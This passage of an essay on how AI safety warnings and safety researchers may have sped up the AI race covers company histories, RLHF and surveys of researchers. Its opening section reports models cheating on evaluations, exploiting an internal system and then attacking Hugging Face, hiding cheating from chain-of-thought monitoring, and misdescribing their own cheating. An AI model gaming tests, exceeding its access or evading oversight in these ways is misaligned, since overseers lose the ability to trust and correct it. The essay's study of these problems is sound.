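Meanwhile, reinforcement learning, developers' main method of improving models, tends to bring back the fault they are removing. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small coding model cheated on 4% of a set of programming problems. After reinforcement learning on a different task that rewarded cheating, it cheated on 41% of them.

AI developers haven't stopped their models from cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in computer hacking exercises. The Decoder reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI infers that the details of training matter a good deal. It adds that testers had reported this kind of behaviour more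 than a year earlier, so training it away may not be easy.

The reward hacking that remains also tends to be harder to see. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded no cheating by Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, the next version, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a different set of tasks. Difficulty could explain some of the gap. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that models rarely tried to cheat on easy problems and that more models tried on harder ones. A customer with simple requests might never encounter cheating, while one with a difficult request is less able to check the result.

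Rogero describes a similar split in research by Anthropic. Models that had learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive in other ways. Human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Asking models about their behaviour isn't conclusive either. In AISI's tests, models that had attempted to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

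Users can tolerate a fault if it is rare enough, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor had. The most common kind of misbehaviour occurred in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. An engineer who gave the model 20 tasks a day would see this about once a month, which is annoying but not much of a reason to stop using it. OpenAI acknowledged the increase but noted that the absolute rate was low.

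Sometimes a developer notices a fault only when something breaks. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, and that the company found out when the system crashed. OpenAI revoked the models' access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to pass messages through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix its software, but the fixes did not remove the models' tendency to look for holes. Developers who try to train such a tendency away by punishing its traces in a model's chain of thought may only teach the model to hide it, as a later section discusses.

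Developers also may not have acted entirely on their own initiative. Researchers at DeepMind published a collection of examples of such cheating in 2020, including a virtual boat that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing its race. Outside testers reported cheating by frontier models in 2025. Developers would surely have discovered the problem themselves, but earlier warnings gave them a name for it and some idea of what to look for. The history of cheating supports Sotala's claim that commercial motives can draw capability researchers into safety work, but it gives much less support to the hope that they will complete that work.

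### Winning over capability researchers

*Reshaping the AI Industry* assumes that the field won't change quickly enough by itself. It considers whether every developer would use a reliable solution to alignment if it made training a model 10% more expensive. If researchers don't care enough about safety to accept the extra expense, the solution may be wasted.

The post's most direct proposal is to talk to researchers and company heads. Most of them have already heard the arguments about AI risk and rejected them, and the post cites research which suggests that new arguments rarely persuade people who know a subject well. Reframing facts they already accept works better. The post also favours approaching a few influential people over appealing to the whole field, because a small number of researchers account for most of the progress. Less directly, safety organisations might attract people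 at the start of their careers with good pay, pleasant working conditions and a field with plenty of easy discoveries left, though probably not the very best researchers, according to the post.

Another proposal is to find safety research that capability researchers would want to do anyway. The industry likes problems that it can measure, divide into parts and turn into products, and alignment problems often have none of these qualities. The post's best candidate is interpretability, because engineers have their own reasons to want to know how a model works. It therefore disagrees with *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, which it describes as saying that alignment research should not advance capabilities at all. If the new work advances capabilities no faster than what the researcher would have done otherwise, any gain in safety is a benefit. The post suggests that if a significant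 fraction of AI researchers advanced alignment at 5% of a specialist's rate, total progress might double or triple. With 49 other researchers for each specialist, doubling it would require winning over about two-fifths of them, and tripling it about four-fifths.

Two further ideas are meant to change what researchers consider normal. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, suggested that if people partly understood their models, the parts they didn't understand would begin to look alarming. By analogy, someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise that a bigger bridge needs calculations. Logan Riggs proposed paying top researchers to spend three months on alignment, with a vast prize for a solution. He expected them to fail and to come away with more respect for the problem. The post supports this plan but notes that the researchers might solve an easier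 problem instead and then argue that they had earned the prize.

John Wentworth objected in the comments that winning over the industry would only give researchers more time. They would still have to solve the technical problems, and computing power would keep getting cheaper until somebody could build a dangerous system in a basement. He also doubted that winning over the industry was necessary, because he thought any group able to solve alignment would probably be ahead on capabilities too.

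Another commenter thought machine-learning researchers undervalued methods for supervising AI, even for commercial purposes, partly because there were so few benchmarks and datasets for them. Safety researchers can help supply these from outside the companies. A test like MASK doesn't fix a model's dishonesty, but it turns a fault that users can't see into a score that rivals can compare, which gives capability researchers a reason to work on it. But they may raise the score without making the model more honest, so someone has to keep checking what the test measures.

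## Did warnings about AI help start the race to build it?

Warnings about AI can contribute to the development they warn against. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who said that AI might destroy humanity, and some of the people who had alarmed those founders also helped them find funding. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that without people like these, there probably wouldn't be a race to build AGI right now. Torres is a fierce critic of the movements that raised the alarm, and the claim is probably too strong, but people who warned about AI did have links to the companies building it.

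### The founding of DeepMind

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky created a mailing list called SL4. According to Salon, the topics it advertised included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contributed to the list, so his link with Yudkowsky began in a forum that invited plans to bring about superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky has since "dramatically changed his mind", according to the New Statesman (2025).

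In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and dangers of AGI. Thiel also gave Yudkowsky's institute early funding. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the summit in 2010, while looking for someone to fund their company. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

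*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to use chess to get Thiel's attention. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him that AGI could be catastrophic.

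Few investors were interested in AGI in 2010, so Yudkowsky's introduction may have saved the founders a long search. But they already had their plan, and somebody who spends a year preparing for a meeting would probably have found another way to get one. Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become expensive and mainstream.

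DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously. Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". As Metz and colleagues tell it, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from AI's risks because they understood them. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy the company, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg offered more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Fear of AI thus helped decide who owned DeepMind, although it didn't stop the founders from building AI.

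### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Around 2012 Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of this, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

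Musk lost what influence this gave him when Google bought the company. In July 2015, at his birthday party, he quarrelled about AI with Larry Page, then the head of Google. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing and the best winning. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had started OpenAI. Earlier that year, Altman had written on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

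The case that a warning started the company is much stronger for OpenAI than for DeepMind. If Musk had thought AI harmless, he would have had less reason to want a rival to Google. (Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb had a similar effect on physicists in 1939, as a later section describes.) But Musk was also angry at losing DeepMind, and in late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI and join it to his car company, Tesla. According to Fortune (2023), his friendship with Page ended in large part because they both tried to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. It is hard to say how much of this came from fear of AI and how much from the two men's competition for the best people.

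Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman was well placed to know, but he may not have been entirely serious. He also joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his contribution, and even Torres, who quotes the remark with approval, thinks Altman was partly trolling.

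OpenAI needed money after Musk left in 2018, and Microsoft supplied $1 billion the next year. Dario Amodei, who led the work on the language model GPT-3, thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to Metz and colleagues, he and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls. Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Two years later, the founders who had objected to Microsoft's $1 billion accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, both competitors of Microsoft.

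### What safety-minded researchers built

Founders' fears helped start the race, but safety researchers also did much of the engineering. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, says in *What just happened?* that researchers who worried about AI had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but mostly did the reverse. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

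| Work | Safety argument for it | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI) | People can discuss human values only with a model strong enough to follow the conversation | Showed rivals what large language models could do |
| WebGPT (OpenAI) | A model that can look things up online will be more honest | Gave ChatGPT much of its code |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Good safety research needs large language models, which are also a safer route to AGI | Was DeepMind's first large language model |
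| Sparrow (DeepMind) | People's judgements can make a chatbot better aligned | Helped prepare the way for Gemini |
| First assistants (Anthropic) | Researchers can tackle alignment directly only if they have a capable assistant to study | Preceded Claude |

Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be far larger than its predecessor. His team trained it on 10,000 of the best chips of the day. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, researchers at the time already called a model large-scale if it used a few dozen chips. Not every safety researcher agreed with Amodei. Paul Christiano told Ngo he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, although Mallaby's book names him among those who favoured aggressive scaling.

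Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher worried about AI, did a good deal to bring DeepMind into the race to build language models when he moved there from OpenAI. DeepMind had taken little notice of GPT-2. Its leaders thought that AGI would have to learn by acting in something like a physical world, and some of its researchers were training virtual characters in simulated worlds. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, though he couldn't say so. He circulated a paper arguing that language already contains much of what people have learned from the world. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, and he later led the development of Sparrow.

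In its first paper, Anthropic said its goal was to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It had no assistant yet, so it first had to build one. The company argued in the paper that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Ngo thinks it is absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly.

Ngo makes a stronger case about what people built than about why they built it. For example, some researchers called language models safer than reinforcement learning and then added reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo treats this as significant evidence that their argument was insincere, but someone might reasonably fear an agent that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a small amount of such training on a model that has learned mostly from human writing. Ngo also withdrew his claim that Amodei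 wouldn't hold back even a paper showing how predictably language models improve with size, after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had held it back for about six months.

### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

RLHF began as a small part of an ambitious plan. Around 2018, safety researchers were trying to work out how people could supervise AI systems that knew more than they did. Irving proposed having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Christiano proposed building a capable system from many models that each imitated a person. RLHF handled the easy case, in which a person can look at what the system has done and judge whether it is good.

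In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others had shown that this could work in video games and simulated robotics. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second system to predict these choices, then rewarded the agent for behaviour that the second system predicted people would prefer. One simulated agent learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. People needed to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

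The researchers then applied the method to language models, starting with tasks such as writing summaries. They measured how far they could train a model to score well with the predictor before people began to like the results less. Yudkowsky praised that work because the researchers had imagined a failure in advance and measured it. When a reader reminded Ngo of this, he said it moved him somewhat towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

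The next step was more obviously useful to a business. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a request for a recipe might produce more requests for recipes. OpenAI used RLHF to produce InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better. John Schulman's team also built WebGPT, which searched the internet to answer questions. Several researchers joined the project hoping it would make models more honest, though a colleague recalls telling them at the time that this was a bad argument. WebGPT browsed unreliably. A team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF.

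ChatGPT came out in late 2022, grew faster than any earlier product and brought many billions of dollars into AI. RLHF had changed little since the backflip, but it was now used mainly to make a product people enjoyed. Ngo says the more ambitious supervision methods that RLHF was meant to lead to mostly never came.

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. If so, RLHF contributed little to the boom.

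Ngo's main evidence against this is a result OpenAI published with InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A smaller model is also much cheaper to run, so this was a large commercial gain.

How strongly the result counts against Christiano depends on how the larger model was trained. OpenAI called it simply GPT-3 in its announcement. A win over plain GPT-3 would show only that some training in following instructions helps, which Christiano doesn't deny. Ngo, citing a figure in the paper, says the larger model had already learned from examples of good answers. If so, the comparison does test Christiano's claim, and RLHF did more for users than a hundredfold increase in size.

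Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, told Ngo that the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same sort of raters who then judged it. Ngo first replied that even a much smaller advantage would show that RLHF mattered, but he later conceded that correcting for the inflation might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

Two other pieces of evidence point the same way as the InstructGPT result, though neither isolates the effect of RLHF. Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in its search engine Bing, said some fairly unhinged things and, according to Ngo, had no RLHF. But it differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. After Sparrow, Hassabis said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was comparing RLHF with raw networks, however, whereas Christiano's alternative was a network trained on good conversations.

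RLHF evidently made chatbots better, and without it OpenAI might have needed more time or money to make one as good. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained only on examples would have failed to attract the public. But two leading companies found RLHF very useful, so it would be odd to treat Christiano's claim as more likely.

Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, makes a different defence. He argues that researchers needed to understand the simple method, human ratings, before they tried debate. Otherwise, if debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether it had helped or the human ratings alone had produced the result. Starting with the simple method is good scientific practice and justifies the early experiments well, but this is a weaker justification for turning that method into a product.

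### Building now to make later progress less sudden

Some safety researchers accepted that they were speeding AI up and thought this would help. They feared an overhang, the same build-up of unused chips, money and ideas that could make a pause end in a sudden advance. They argued that if developers used up these resources early, progress would be slower later, when AI would be more dangerous.

Christiano made this case for RLHF. Without it, he wrote, people would keep underestimating what AI systems could do, then catch up abruptly when they realised their mistake. He also preferred that the first run to train a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a developer able to raise $100 billion could then follow it with a run only 10 times as large, rather than 100 times.

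For example, suppose that AI becomes dangerous over a range of four doublings in ability, and that better chips add one doubling a year. If researchers start early and their ideas also add one doubling a year, AI takes two years to cross the range. If they start late, the easy ideas are still untried and might add three doublings a year, so AI crosses the range in one year. Starting early makes dangerous AI arrive sooner but gives everyone an extra year to study systems that are nearly dangerous. That year may be more useful than a year spent studying weak systems.

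But suppose the early products attract so much investment that chips add three doublings a year instead of one. AI then crosses the range in one year despite the early start, so the researchers have brought the danger closer and gained nothing.

Ngo thinks something like this happened. AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also complains that people chose whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed something else would hold AI back. Some defended faster research by saying chips were scarce, while others defended more investment. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up every ingredient of progress, no limit will be left to slow AI down later.

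Ngo remembers Altman also arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster research would reduce the danger from a stock of unused chips. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased that stock, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

Both sides now have to account for the possibility that AI will soon improve its own software very quickly without needing more chips. Ngo says that if this happens, everyone who rushed to use up the spare hardware will have helped bring it about sooner. One reader answered that self-improvement would still be slower with fewer chips, so it would be better for it to happen early. Another replied that it now seems likely to coincide with the steepest rise in chip investment, which would be about the worst possible time.

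The overhang argument is coherent, but it works only if early progress doesn't attract much more money and talent. A successful product for the general public would attract both, so anyone who used the argument to justify such a product was assuming it wouldn't succeed.

### What would have happened anyway

By 2012, a scientific result had set off a commercial race for AI talent. Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise flowers, dogs and cars with surprising accuracy. As Metz and colleagues recount, the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join, and they decided to hold an auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft quit twice, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. None of this required anyone to believe that AI might end the world, which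 is hard to reconcile with Torres's claim that there would probably be no race without the doomers.

Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build large language models. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Facebook also failed to interest their managers. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for something so vague.

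Ngo thinks she goes too far, because computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two years, an experiment that costs $10 million in one year costs $2.5 million four years later. Sooner or later, a company that wouldn't fund the experiment at the first price will fund it at the lower one. One of his readers guessed that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. This guess fits the evidence better than a few weeks or several decades, and it leaves a good deal of responsibility with the people who went first.

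Some readers replied to Ngo that nobody needed to have made a mistake. They argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, so any group that worked on both would have made more progress on capabilities. Engineers have quick tests of ability, but nobody yet has a comparable test of whether a superintelligence would be safe. This explains why capabilities advanced more than alignment, but not why people who knew they were better at accelerating AI than at making it safe continued to do both.

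Readers also disputed whether "pessimization" is the right word, since that depends on the comparison. One wrote that a group pessimises a goal only if it leaves the goal worse off than if the group had done nothing. By that standard, the safety community as a whole probably hasn't pessimised alignment, because almost nobody else was working on it. Another compared the community with a version of itself that had refused to do capabilities work. If most of Anthropic's staff had worked on alignment instead, alignment would probably be further along at today's level of AI. The second comparison is less favourable to the community, but closer to a choice its members actually had.

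Safety-minded companies may also have made AI better than their likely replacements would have. 307th's defence of the company heads, described earlier, rests partly on this claim. Marks says that today's AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and that they can help with work that has no answer key, including research into their own behaviour. He thinks past safety work contributed to all of this. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected but attributes most of that to luck.

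Anthropic's handling of its first chatbot shows why the question is hard to settle, since it can be cited as evidence that the company was right to hold back, that it should have raced harder, or that its founders should never have scaled up GPT-3. Amodei says the company had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back for fear of speeding up the race, and Ngo gives it credit for this. OpenAI then released a chatbot anyway, which seems to confirm that restraint by one company achieves little. But OpenAI could do so partly because Amodei and other safety researchers had spent years there building what it needed. One reader thought Anthropic might have become the best-known AI company, with more influence over politicians, if it had released its chatbot first.

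Ngo doubts that anyone can work out such counterfactuals reliably, least of all someone whose job depends on the answer. One common mistake, which a reader described as "a kind of accounting fraud", is to count the good effects of your work as extra while assuming that the bad effects would have happened anyway. An honest account has to treat both the same way. If another company would soon have built ChatGPT, it might soon have found ways to make its chatbot polite as well.

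### The warning, the attention and the confidence

A warning about AI could have helped create an AI company in three ways. The warning could have persuaded people that AI was dangerous. The attention it attracted could have persuaded people that AI was possible and important, whatever they thought of the danger. Or people who accepted the warning could have believed they would build AI more safely than anyone else.

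The belief that AI is dangerous does not by itself give anyone a reason to build it. Yudkowsky's institute came to hold that belief more firmly than anyone else and chose to keep its research private. Christiano's opposition to scaling up GPT-2 suggests that the belief could be a reason not to build AI, even inside OpenAI.

The attention that warnings drew to AI is a more plausible cause. A warning that AI might take over the world also implies that it might be the most powerful technology ever made, and some listeners will care only about the power. One of Ngo's readers thought that drawing attention to AGI would inevitably cause some people to race towards it. The Singularity Summit also brought founders and investors together, and Thiel could fund DeepMind without sharing Legg's fears. This effect should be weaker for most negative-only research today. Investors already know that AI matters,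 and a report that a chatbot flatters its users gives nobody a reason to start a rival company, though a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking might give some people one.

Fear of AI led to new AI companies mainly because the founders trusted themselves more than others to build it. DeepMind's founders thought they understood the risks better than others did. Musk and Altman thought somebody other than Google should build AGI, and Amodei's group thought the same about OpenAI. Each new company then became another developer for worried people to distrust. Some founders may have wanted to build AI anyway and justified it by telling themselves that they were the right people to do it. Ngo says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he suspects that similar feelings warped the reasoning of colleagues who were less interested in prestige than he was.

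The early warnings encouraged this confidence because they came with an alternative. For years Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself, before anyone careless could build a dangerous one. Musk, Altman and Amodei kept the idea that careful people should build superintelligence first, but dropped the institute's condition that they understand it before building it.

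## Do warnings change what AI researchers believe and do?

The founders of the leading AI companies responded to warnings about AI by building it. Most researchers never start a company, and they affect AI development mainly through the jobs they take, the problems they work on and when they object. A warning might persuade a researcher that AI is dangerous without changing any of these choices.

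### What surveys of researchers show

The newest detailed figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports answers given by a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025), and Karanam analysed the replies to the survey's one open question in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* AI Impacts, a research group, ran an older and better-known survey in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part, compared with 4% for the UCL survey (AI Impacts, *FAQ*).

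| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| UCL, 2024 | 4,260 researchers | Should AI be developed as fast as possible? | 29% for, about 40% against |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 researchers | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
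| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, about half of whom got this version | How likely are advances in AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The UCL team asked for each person's greatest worry, so the answers don't establish Karanam's conclusion that extinction isn't what worries AI researchers. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of more fake news might well answer "fake news". Malicious use was the most common answer, at just under 11%, and another 4% of replies mentioned keeping AI aligned or under control. Many researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few name it as their greatest worry, so the two older surveys are compatible.

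Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2024, only about 40% were against developing AI as fast as possible, a milder position that anyone who wants to slow AI down should share. The surveys' different wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, unless many researchers want to slow the frontier and speed up everything else. A different mix of respondents could explain it, especially as few of the people UCL invited replied.

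The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2023. Between those surveys, people published many warnings and ChatGPT came out. But the median can stay the same even if some researchers become much more worried. If five researchers put the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and warnings then persuade the last two to say 30% and 50%, the median is still 5%, though the mean rises from 5% to almost 18%. The real answers in 2023 were similarly skewed towards high estimates.

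Some researchers distrust the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people invited, and he declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If enough sceptics declined, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the figure.

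That last result gives some reason to doubt that warnings persuade people, because those who had heard least about the danger were, at the median, as worried as everyone else.

### Evidence about speed

The expert panel's answers suggest that researchers' fears depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. In the panel's slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. If an expert accepts the panel's risk figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and considers only these two scenarios, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.6%. If new evidence raises that chance to 80%, the expert's estimate rises to 8.4%, although the expert has learned nothing new about how dangerous a given system is.

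A measurement of what AI can do may therefore alarm researchers more than an argument about what it might do. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a report on how fast these models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their forecasts in response. Paul Christiano, whose defence of RLHF came up earlier, predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. He had already told people in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. But Christiano has worried about AI for most of his career, and Mowshowitz also found plenty of sceptics. A report that further alarms people who were already worried may have little effect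 on the rest of the field.

### What persuades researchers

In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two big machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments to them: that people may fail to give an advanced system the goals they intend, and that such a system would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off, whatever its goals were. The researchers disagreed about both. Some expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of their work, a version of Sotala's hope, and others pointed out that people have trouble aligning one another.

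Gates and Collin Burns then tested introductory texts and talks on 28 machine-learning researchers, who rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers' favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, on how models gain new behaviours as they grow. Carlsmith's talk on why advanced AI might seek power came last, just behind an essay by the analyst Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. In general, the researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material by outsiders.

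With 28 readers, the exact order means little. Readers may also like a text because agreeing with it would require less of them. Steinhardt's posts are largely compatible with continuing ordinary research, while Carlsmith's talk is about the possible end of human control. Researchers may already have agreed with a text before reading it, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

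Safety researchers have made similar complaints about their own side. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Many interviewees had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in mind, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview. Its defenders could reply that a warning everybody finds reasonable may have left out the danger.

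A warning can also fail because researchers don't know the arguments behind it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Gates's second argument. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

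Field suggests that this gap in knowledge influences how people judge the risk. The reverse is also possible, since people who are frightened of AI have more reason to read about it, and people who find the idea silly stop reading early. AI Impacts, with a far larger sample, found that people who had thought little about the subject were no less worried at the median, which also counts against Field's explanation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, suggests in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that some sceptics have met only weak versions of the arguments and so feel justified in dismissing the strong ones.

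People who turn up to hear a warning have mostly accepted it already, so a proper test of persuasion would need researchers who aren't already interested, and they are difficult to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before anyone spoke, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

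### From belief to conduct

About six months after Gates's interviews, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had lastingly changed their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So even if everyone who acted had also changed their beliefs, fewer than a third of those whose beliefs changed did anything new at work. People were reporting on themselves to someone they had met, and "something new" could be as small as reading a paper. An hour's private conversation is also a much stronger warning than most researchers ever get.

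The interviews suggest why so few acted. Gates asked 55 of the researchers, mostly those who hadn't rejected the arguments outright, whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Others said they had different skills and priorities, or wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems. A warning alone can at most provide such examples. It doesn't give researchers a project to work on, just as it doesn't give developers a safer design.

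Yampolskiy gives a harsher explanation. He counts people who accept the risk but don't act on it as a kind of denier, and points to the careers, share options and reputations that depend on continued AI development. Conflicts of interest surely matter, but "denier" is a bad description of somebody who believes in the danger and either can't think of anything useful to do or believes that staying in the job is useful.

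In September 2026 several people who feared that AI might cause human extinction acted on that fear in different ways. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining research, which is capabilities work. He resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger and Nanda were still working for AI companies when they spoke out. Two months earlier, 1,171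 people working for AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field.

A researcher who believes that AI may kill everyone has a reason to stay and work on safety if they think companies will carry on regardless, and a reason to leave if they think each extra researcher makes the race worse. Coxon's case is also poor evidence that published warnings influence researchers, because he wrote about fears he had heard from the people around him. Based on the reasoning in an earlier section, his departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, but his warning spread widely. His post had 24 million views within two days, and Perrigo (2026) credits him in *The AI Tipping Point* with drawing attention to AI safety.

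People who decide not to join an AI company are much harder to trace than people who resign from one. A graduate student who reads about AI risk and never applies to OpenAI doesn't appear in any survey of its staff, and may not tell anyone. Public cases therefore over-represent people who joined and later changed their minds. They also leave out most of the people who joined a company because they accepted the arguments, as Ngo and many of his colleagues did.

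### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers to have changed their minds about AI risk. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, so critics could not easily dismiss them as outsiders.

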